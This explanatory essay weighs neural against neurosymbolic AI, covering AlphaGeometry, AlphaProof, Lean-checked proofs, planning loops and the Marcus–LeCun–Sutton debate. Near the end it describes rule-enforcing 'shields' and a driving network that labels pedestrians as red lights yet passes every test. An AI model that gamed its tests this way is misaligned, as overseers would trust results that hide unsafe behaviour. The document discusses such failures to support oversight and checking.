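The counting networks provide better evidence because their errors had a pattern. Swapping one count for another failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, whereas a computer program can replace 3 with 17 as easily as with 4. People show similar effects of size and distance when they compare numbers. The networks saw small numbers more often in training, which may explain part of the pattern, but exact symbols would not show such an effect. The traces of particular words in Llama's role codes also suggest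 approximation. These networks are therefore best described as approximating symbols, but that description doesn't fit every network that solves such tasks. Grant and colleagues' small transformers matched the number of tokens without keeping a running count. At each step they went back over the whole sequence, in effect adding one for each token read and subtracting one for each token produced.

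A more decisive experiment would replace a model's vectors with those the formula produces, on tasks where rules hold only partly, as in most ordinary uses of language. If the model performed just as well, the differences between the two sets of vectors would be noise. If it performed worse, and no better choice of roles restored its performance, the differences would contain useful information that the symbols leave out. McCoy and colleagues have made this replacement only on tasks that a short program could do perfectly.

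## What have combined neural and symbolic systems achieved?

Engineers can connect a neural network to a symbolic program instead of waiting for the network to develop symbols of its own. Some of the best-known results in AI have come from systems built this way, though how many depends on what counts as a combination.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

In *The Third AI Summer* (2022), the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types by how they combine their neural and symbolic parts. The last example in the table is newer than the article.

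| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A network that translates text |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through moves and uses networks to judge them |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
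| A symbolic program produces the examples that a network learns from | A network trained to solve integrals on problems from algebra software |
| Rules become part of the network's structure | Logic Tensor Networks, which build logical formulas into a network |
| A network calls a symbolic program when it needs one | ChatGPT looking up the distance from Chicago to Tokyo in Wolfram Alpha |

The first row covers every language model, since text consists of symbols, and the last covers any model that uses a calculator. Kautz thought the last had the most potential, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a page on his research, describes the aim as giving language models formal reasoning tools. Belle and Marcus also count models that run code, though they add in a footnote that people disagree about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program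 that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. One difference is that a SAT solver has its own method of reasoning, while Python only runs the method the model writes.

Which successes count as combining neural and symbolic methods depends on the definition. Seven possible examples are AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion in 2016, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof in 2024, the Olympiad gold medals of 2025, and three mathematical results from 2026. If the designers must have built in a symbolic part that helps find the answer, only the first three clearly qualify. If a network that uses a tool also qualifies, so do the three results from 2026, because the models wrote proofs for Lean to check. If a system only has to take in and produce symbols, all seven qualify. The label is therefore a poor guide to what the symbolic part contributes, which is easier to judge when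 someone has run the system without that part.

### AlphaGeometry, step by step

Olympiad geometry problems often need an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many to choose from, and a program that only draws conclusions from given facts will never add one. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which uses a small language model to choose the construction. The paper illustrates the method with a proof that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

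1. The symbolic engine applies its rules to the given facts until nothing new follows. It does not reach the conclusion.
2. The network reads the problem and proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again, now with the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine had failed again, the network would have proposed another point, and the loop would have continued until it found a proof or reached a limit. A problem from the 2015 Olympiad took three added points. (The triangle itself doesn't strictly need one. Pappus's ancient proof, which Ashby thought a program had been the first to find, compares the triangle with its own mirror image.)

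The engine uses forward chaining to apply rules that have the same form as the grandparent rule. A second component handles algebra. If the angle between lines 1 and 2 equals the angle between lines 3 and 4, this component writes d₁ − d₂ = d₃ − d₄, where each d is the direction of a line. It combines many such equations to find new ones.

The symbolic engine also produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful construction. The process yielded 100 million theorems with proofs, none written by people, and about 9 million of the proofs used at least one such point.

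### With and without the network

The test had 30 geometry problems from Olympiads since 2000. An average gold medallist would solve about 26 of them and an average silver medallist about 23.

Two other groups later tried the same problems without a neural network. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used a technique from 1978 that rewrites a diagram as polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept AlphaGeometry's loop but replaced the network with much simpler ways of choosing points.

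| System | Neural network? | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | Yes | 0 |
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues reported it | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| The engine, with points proposed by GPT-4 | Yes | 15 |
| The engine, with points from human-written rules | No | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | No | 15 |
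| Wu's method together with AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine, with random points | No | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' full system, HAGeo | No | 28 |

Trinh and colleagues reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, 11 more than its engine solved without the network. But they had underestimated Wu's method, a competing system. Sinha and colleagues ran it on a laptop, where it solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. Two of the 15 were among the five that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27. Duan and colleagues also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which lowers its score to 24.

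Random points did so well partly because Duan and colleagues had made the engine about 20 times faster, which let their system make 4,096 attempts at a problem, each with several new points. HAGeo instead chooses points by drawing the diagram with actual coordinates and looking for places where something unusual happens, such as three lines meeting at one point. On a larger set of 409 problems, with the same engine and 2,048 attempts each, random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263. Choosing points well therefore still helps, but on these problems people could write down what makes a point a good choice.

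AlphaGeometry solved only 177 of the 409 problems. But it ran with its own slower engine and a smaller search than in 2024, so this comparison does not show that its network chooses worse points than HAGeo does.

Improving both the neural and symbolic parts has worked best. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system with a better engine and several language models solved 42 of 50 Olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 16. Duan and colleagues say that system solved all of the original 30 problems. A good engine can also reduce the need for training data. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid that solved 22 of the 30 after its network had trained on 100,000 problems, while AlphaGeometry had solved 21 after training on 20 million.

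### From Lean to ordinary language

A specialised engine suits geometry because a fairly small set of rules covers much of it. For other areas of mathematics, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which works inside Lean. People or programs first write the problem in Lean's formal language. The network then proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or carries it out and returns what remains to be proved. The system searches through many such steps. Lean checks any complete proof, and training rewards the steps that led to it.

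At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported their combined score as 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The systems had help that contestants do not get. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, reports that experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Many geometry questions could not be stated in Lean because its library lacked many geometrical ideas, including the circle inscribed in a triangle. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

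A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and human graders marked the answers. Neither used Lean in the contest.

The improvement may not have come from dropping Lean, because the models were also a year newer, and the company Harmonic solved the same number of problems in 2025 with Aristotle, a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. The language models did show that a network could do mathematics at this level without a symbolic program to correct it at each step. They also avoided the translation, which remains a weak point of formal systems.

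*MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and then proves them. It proved all 43 past Olympiad problems in one set, but only after experts had repaired the translations of 14. In a separate benchmark that other researchers wrote in Lean, it proved 12 of 14 statements and found counterexamples to the other two, which were false because they omitted a necessary condition. It also translated and proved a problem from the 2026 Olympiad without expert repairs.

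MechGeo divides the work differently from AlphaGeometry. Its language model plans the proof and breaks it into smaller claims, and algebra software settles each one. For a problem from 2008, this replaced one system of 16 equations in 22 variables with six systems of three equations in 10 variables each, plus two small ones that used the problem's symmetry. Wu's method tends to run out of memory on large systems of equations, so a good plan can determine whether a problem is solvable.

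### Did Lean find the proofs of 2026 or check them?

Lean can guide the search for a proof, as it did in AlphaProof, or check an existing argument. In most of the major results of 2026, it seems to have been used more for checking than for guiding the search.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of exchanging ideas with Claude, a language model. Alpöge started with an easier setting, then steered the work towards another in which two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Lean plays no part in this account of how they found the idea, but it must have shaped the details, because writing 17 million lines of formal proof takes many rounds of rejected code and corrections.

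Lean mattered more for whether people believed the result. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong, and that only a four-page note accompanied this one. Experts would normally need months or years to check such a claim, but the organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day.

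Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. The two false statements that MechGeo found show why this second check matters. Here the risk of stating the wrong theorem was small, because Lean's library already contained a definition of the hypothesis.

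In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to turn known mathematics into code that Lean, a proof checker, would accept. Lean's feedback could therefore guide most of the work.

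The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a simple form of the problem that SAT solvers tackle. Given a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Clever methods need fewer steps, but under the hypothesis none can beat cⁿ, for some fixed number c greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, that beats this limit with a running time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model had found the core of such an algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

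OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof, which was unusual for the field. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had suggested that few theorems in computer science existed in Lean because formal proofs there are far longer than the human versions. Lean probably served as a check in this case too. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could follow the main idea without the code.

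| Result | Where the argument came from | Lean's role |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad | A network searching inside Lean | Training, search and checking |
| Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad | Language models writing in English | None in the contest |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles's proof and later work | Guided the agents' writing and checked it |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Language models | Probably checking only |
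| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Checked the result and shaped the details |

The September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations belongs with the last two. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found it, and that Lean then gave others confidence in it.

Some of the year's results first appeared as ordinary papers, including a set that OpenAI released in early October. One contains a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, certain exceptions to the expected pattern of prime numbers, do not exist. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, describes how mathematicians then competed to shorten the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, got it down to three pages. No one can read 17 million lines of Lean this way. But *Anthropic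 Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) notes that critics had found OpenAI's October papers confident and vague, a complaint that does not apply to code that Lean either accepts or rejects.

Lean may also have helped to train the models, since it can check any number of formal proofs without error. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If Lean did help with training, a symbolic program could have contributed a great deal to a network that later works without it.

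### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

Robots allow a more direct comparison, because a planning program is easy to add or leave out. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared a hybrid with π0 on a simulated robot arm solving the Tower of Hanoi with blocks in place of disks. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a single large network that receives camera images and an instruction and controls the robot's movements.

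In the hybrid, a symbolic planner decides the order of moves, and small networks locate the blocks and carry out each move. The hybrid learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking, with human labels linking one arrangement of blocks to the next. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. A second version of π0 received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

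| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Fine-tuning π0 took more than a day and a half and about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly 80 times as much energy, not counting the energy used for π0's original training. The hybrid also ran without a graphics processor.

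In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the study as support for the Apple group's conclusions about reasoning models. The scores for single moves suggest another explanation for the three-block result. Three blocks take seven moves. If π0 completes each move 87% of the time, it will complete all seven about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to its actual score of 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which scored 95%. Most of the difference therefore comes from how reliably each system picks up and places a block. Duggan and colleagues likewise found that π0 failed mainly because it missed its targets, and seldom because it lost track of the order of moves.

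The four-block result is better evidence of whether π0 learned the rules. With an 87% success rate per move, a robot that followed the right order would complete all 15 moves about 12% of the time, but π0 never did. It repeated the movements for three blocks and took the first block to the wrong place. The version given a correct plan made the same mistake, so adding a planner to this network did not help. The hybrid's advantage came from combining the planner with small networks that could carry out its instructions exactly.

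All of this happened in simulation, with a puzzle whose rules are ideal for a planner. Two other studies used real robot arms:

- *NS-VLA* (2026) breaks an instruction into symbolic steps for a network to follow. It succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for a rival network without such steps. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the steps may not explain the whole gap.
- *SkipVLA* (2026) leaves the network in place and hands over only the movements through empty space, which a conventional path planner can calculate on an ordinary processor. Energy use per successful trial fell by 52.4% with one network and 29.1% with another.

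The second comparison better isolates the planner's effect, because the same network runs with and without it. But a path planner works with positions and distances more than with symbols, so a strict definition of "neurosymbolic" might exclude it.

### AlexNot and the price of a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so it is hard to write the rules in advance or to learn them from many examples. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, typically in a couple of minutes.

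AlexNot, a program with no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public puzzles. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the short program that best accounts for the examples. It starts from simple candidates, changes and combines them over many rounds, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on one processor and costs $0.000035.

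Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the network that had won the benchmark's 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had scored about 28% on the leaderboard and 24% on the final, hidden puzzles, so AlexNot probably added a few percentage points by solving puzzles that the network missed. The leaderboard and the public set use different puzzles, so the rise from 13.33% to 31.53% does not measure the network's contribution.

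Large language models score much higher than AlexNot. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%, at about a dollar a puzzle, and the leading models have improved a good deal since then. AlexNot is more than 25,000 times cheaper, but nothing suggests that running it for longer would close a gap of more than 60 points. Case and Danger wrote it as a proof of concept and do not propose a return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot contains no neural network, but they used Claude, which is one, to help write the code.

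## Must neural and symbolic methods be combined?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that AI would also need to rely heavily on symbolic methods, according to Scientific American. But people who agree that symbolic methods are needed can mean different things. The table separates four claims and illustrates them with 9,247 × 9,019, a multiplication that GPT-4 once got wrong.

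| Claim | What it means for the multiplication |
|---|---|
| Symbolic operations must be built into the network | Designers give the network itself a way to apply one rule to any number |
| A network needs outside symbolic tools | Designers connect a calculator that works out or checks the answer |
| Learning to write and run programs is enough | Training teaches the network to write a line of Python and run it |
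| Combination is not needed for ability but is worth having | The network can get the answer alone, but a calculator is cheaper and doesn't slip |

The claim that networks need outside tools and the claim that learning to program is enough can describe very similar systems, because a calculator and a Python interpreter are both outside software. Under the first claim, engineers must decide where the symbolic program goes and when it overrules the network, whereas under the second, training can leave those decisions to the network.

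### Building symbols into the network

Marcus made the fullest case for built-in symbols in *The Algebraic Mind*, a 2001 book about the human mind. As Marcus (2025) recalls in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, the book argued that three things are indispensable: variables with operations that work on any value, structured representations in which "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" differ in a predictable way, and records that distinguish individuals from kinds. Marcus suspected that people are born with this machinery because simple three-layer networks failed to learn parts of it and babies seemed to have some of it already.

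LeCun's digit reader learned much more efficiently because it had a built-in assumption that a stroke is the same wherever it appears. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus (2022) suggested that built-in symbols might improve efficiency even more.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computing power work best in the long run, by a large margin. Building human knowledge into a program helps during a typical research project, because the available computing power changes little in that time. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. *The bitter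 lesson of AI research* reproduces a passage in which Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods that can discover simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, rather than the ideas themselves.

This lesson counts against hand-written knowledge more than against symbols. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning, and a chess program that searches through millions of positions is a symbolic system. Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines such a search with a neural network.

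In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer to classify photographs without the assumption that LeCun had built into his networks. With about 1.3 million training pictures, it did worse than comparable networks that had the assumption. With 300 million, it did slightly better. Marcus could cite the result as evidence that built-in structure reduces the data needed, and Sutton as evidence that enough data makes it unnecessary.

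In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun objected that a symbolic module is incompatible with deep learning because it makes discrete choices, so gradient descent has no slope to follow through it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a November report from a workshop of the French research agency CNRS, calls this a misconception. According to the report, training needs a slope for the network's weights, but not for the symbolic part.

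For example, suppose a network has to read two handwritten digits, and the only feedback is that they add up to 3. The network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 2. It gives the second digit equal chances of being a 1 or a 2. Only 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 add up to 3, with probabilities 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The first combination is nine times as likely, so the symbolic program can set the training target for the second digit to a 90% chance of being a 2. Ordinary training then adjusts the network's weights toward that target.

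Engineers can build symbols into neural networks, but it is less clear that they must. The claim that they must would be false if a network without built-in symbols learned to apply a rule to any value in any role. The role codes in Llama come close to this, and a plain multilayer network learned such codes for a very small task, so the strict claim looks wrong. The weaker claim that a network needs built-in symbols to learn from as little data as a child does is still open. A general-purpose network that mastered a language from 100 million words or fewer would count against it.

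Marcus's position in 2022 was more cautious than the strict claim. He accepted that a system might learn to manipulate symbols, and wrote that either this ability or "something else" that makes it possible to learn is innate. This position is harder to refute because every network starts with a design and a training method, so he could attribute any success to that "something else".

### Pairing a network with a checker

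Other researchers want to leave the network as it is and have a symbolic program check its answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Much of their evidence comes from Blocks World, a planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 problems. It solved 4% when misleading names replaced the ordinary words for the actions, a change that would not affect a conventional planner.

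Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers did not help. In one test, it had to colour the points of a diagram so that no two linked points had the same colour. It sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it as correct, and then gave a wrong one.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to put B on A.

1. The language model proposes picking up B and putting it on A.
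2. The checker works through the plan using a formal description of each action. It rejects the plan because A is still on top of B.
3. The model receives this objection and proposes moving A to the table first, then putting B on A.
4. The checker finds no fault, and the system returns the plan.

Any plan the system returns is correct according to the formal description, but the system can return a plan only if the language model generates it. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the ordinary Blocks World problems but only about 10% of those with misleading names. If every attempt had succeeded independently at the rates of 34% and 4%, 15 attempts would have solved almost all the ordinary problems and nearly half of the others. This rough comparison suggests that GPT-4 kept failing on the same hard problems.

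The loop is a sound way to get reliable plans from an unreliable model, but the claim that language models cannot plan has held up less well. Kambhampati and colleagues reasoned that a system which takes a fixed amount of time to produce each word cannot be doing principled reasoning, since some problems need far more time than others. But a reasoning model can take more time by writing more words. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that training on planning problems only turns planning into "approximate retrieval" from memory. That explanation is hard to reconcile with later results on new problems.

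The most important of these is Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow win over the best conventional planner, which Corrêa (2025) reports in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The problems were newly written, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. The planner still had one advantage, because conventional planners normally fail by running out of time or memory, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work. Some researchers remain unconvinced. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the planning ability of language models as "contested", citing mostly older tests.

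Belle and Marcus apply a similar argument to reasoning in general. They point out that logical reasoning should work whatever names or symbols a problem contains, but that language models may struggle with slight variations of familiar problems. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable". That conclusion would be wrong if models without any symbolic help matched models with it on new problems of increasing length, even when the names changed. Gemini met part of this test by staying competitive with the planners when the names changed.

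### Symbols as a learned skill

Browning and LeCun agree with Marcus that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols. They think the question is whether engineers have to build this ability in or a network can learn it. They favour a theory in which people first understand the world without symbols, by simulating what might happen and predicting the best outcome. On this theory, words, maps and mathematics are cultural inventions that people learn to use. Hinton similarly thinks an AI network only needs to use symbols correctly, and that it can do so without symbolic rules inside.

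The human brain is the strongest evidence for this view. *Can Neural Systems Grow Symbolic Rules?* (2026) points out that people are, in a broad sense, neural systems, and that they invented logic, formal proof and programming languages. Marcus could reply that evolution may have first given the brain some of the machinery this required. But people still have to learn long division, and they do it much more reliably with outside tools such as pencil and paper.

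A network that can write Python programs can use exact variables even if it has none itself, because Python supplies them. Marcus objects that the network still has to write the right program, and that it does this by relying on similarity to its training examples, so he expects faulty code whenever a problem is unfamiliar.

In 2022 the two sides disagreed about what the same failures showed. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. Browning and LeCun saw this as one more hurdle and noted that critics had wrongly declared networks stuck several times before. Marcus replied that past progress guarantees nothing, and he attributed these failures to a specific problem, the difficulty of generalising beyond the training data. One of his examples was that the language model Minerva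 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Within two years, a much smaller network could multiply nine-digit numbers without a calculator, so Browning and LeCun were right about that example.

Problems with newly invented rules would be a better test of whether learning to program is enough. It would not be enough if models kept writing wrong programs for such problems despite more training, while systems with a purpose-built symbolic part solved them. The work on 3-SAT in October 2026 is evidence that it is enough. A Claude model found the core of an algorithm that most experts had believed could not exist, so it could not have copied the solution from a familiar program.

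Even so, a network that needs no purpose-built symbolic part in use may have depended on one during training. Marra and colleagues note that developers also use theorem provers and other symbolic programs to produce training feedback.

Sutton rejects both hand-built symbols and the usual way of training language models. He told *Nature*, in the article that *Scientific American* reprinted, that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted" element was probably a mistake. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from experience.

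### The quarrel over credit

ChatGPT gained a code interpreter in 2023, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could run Python while working on an answer. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI introduced Grok 4, which scored much higher with tools than without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. Marcus called the graph of these scores one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen. However, Grok 4's tools included internet access as well as Python, so part of the improvement may have come from looking up facts.

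After the source code for Anthropic's programming agent leaked, Marcus (2026) concluded in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent, Claude Code, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He described a 3,167-line section of the code with 486 branch points and IF-THEN rules nested 12 levels deep. In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

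Critics answer that the network has only learned to use ordinary software. One commenter in the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* read Marcus's argument as a surrender, writing that if access to Python counts as a win for his approach, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

Marcus says companies build this ability in instead of having the model learn it, which is only half true of o3. Engineers supplied the interpreter and connected it to the model, but OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when and how to use its tools.

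Marcus's earlier writing helps to settle whether he changed his claim afterwards.

| Year | What Marcus wrote | How well code tools fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Variables, structured representations and records of individuals are indispensable, and the ability to manipulate symbols may be innate | Partly: Python provides all three, but the network learned to use it |
| 2018 | Deep learning is good at classifying what it perceives and symbolic systems at inference and abstraction, so it may be right to integrate them | Partly: the integration happened, but the network does much of the inference |
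| 2022 | Any system that uses both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid, even if it learned to do so | Fully |

This comparison supports Marcus against the charge that he changed his position after the event. He was recommending hybrids in 2018 and defined them very broadly in 2022, before ChatGPT had a code interpreter. He also met real opposition from Hinton, who in 2018 compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Hinton's remarks now look too dismissive, although he was mocking programs put in by people, which are not quite the same as programs a language model writes for itself.

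The success of code tools shows that hybrids are useful but not that AI needs them, so the critics have the better case on this point. The broad definition of a hybrid also makes the claim of necessity almost impossible to refute. Marcus doubts that even GPT-4 was a pure language model, because he suspects that its safety filters used symbolic rules. Nearly every commercial product is a hybrid by that standard, since ordinary code surrounds every network. Other supporters of combining the methods use a stricter definition, such as Kambhampati and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that a one-way pipeline, in which a language model translates a problem and hands it to a solver, does not deserve the name neurosymbolic.

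The claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic code is easier to test. Someone could keep the surrounding software and change the model, then keep the model and simplify the software. A related comparison comes from SWE-agent, a program released by Princeton researchers in 2024, with specially designed tools that let a language model fix real software bugs. With GPT-4o it fixed about 23% of the bugs in a standard test. A year later, the team released a version with about 100 lines of code, which gave the model only a command line. With a newer model it fixed about 65%. The improvement must have come mainly from the network, since the symbolic code around it had become far simpler. But both versions used symbolic tools, so the comparison does not show that a network can do without them.

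Marcus does not think code tools are enough for general intelligence. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic methods "likely necessary" but not sufficient. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus thinks AI also needs better models of the world and better reasoning about time and space, which he expects to take at least a decade.

### Guarantees, cost and oversight

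Marra and colleagues give a reason to combine neural and symbolic methods that would hold even if networks could reason. They distinguish between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing the rule. Training can penalise a robot for entering a forbidden area, but the robot may still enter it if the reward is large enough or the situation is new. A "shield" is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks any that break the rule. A more capable network might break the rule less often, but only the shield can guarantee that the robot never breaks it.

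That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information the shield receives. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the correct action is the same in both cases, the network might learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test. If engineers then reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle could drive into a pedestrian while obeying its formal rules.

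Language models can cause a checker to fail in a similar way. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that was right in all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the language model broke the problem down incorrectly and gave the checker the wrong parts. Lean has the same limitation, since it can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is the one someone meant to prove.

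If people get the specification right, a symbolic check can cover far more cases than testing can. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes language models that write a planning program together with a proof that the program works for every valid problem of a given type. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model.

Combining neural and symbolic methods can also reduce the amount of data a system needs. Scientific American reports on a system by Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, that answers questions about the positions of objects in a picture. Mao says a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. With a symbolic program to handle the relations between objects, 70,000 are enough, and 7,000 still give 92%. Needing fewer examples is most useful when they are scarce, and less useful to a company that already has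 a language model able to do the task.

Adding a symbolic program does not always make a system faster. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The whole process was considerably slower when the models translated each puzzle into a formal language for a conventional planner than when they reasoned alone.

In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Sun predicts that symbols will matter less to machines and more to the people who supervise them. Sun starts from the premise that every model of the world leaves something out and that explicit reasoning makes up for what is missing. For example, a driver can't keep track of every vehicle at an intersection, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that shared detailed information could manage without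 the light, but pedestrians and city officials would still need it. Sun expects formal rules, specifications and proofs to survive because people will likewise need something simple enough to understand and check.

Sun's prediction about people is convincing, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports it. Experts could accept 17 million lines of code within a day only because Lean had checked them. The prediction about machines is weaker. The problem 9,247 × 9,019 is fully specified, but someone or something still has to do the calculation. The same is true of a chess position or a 3-SAT problem. Marra and colleagues also report that symbolic tools are already central to the leading models and that SAT solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. If better models use such programs for their own work at least as often as today's do, Sun will have been wrong about machines.

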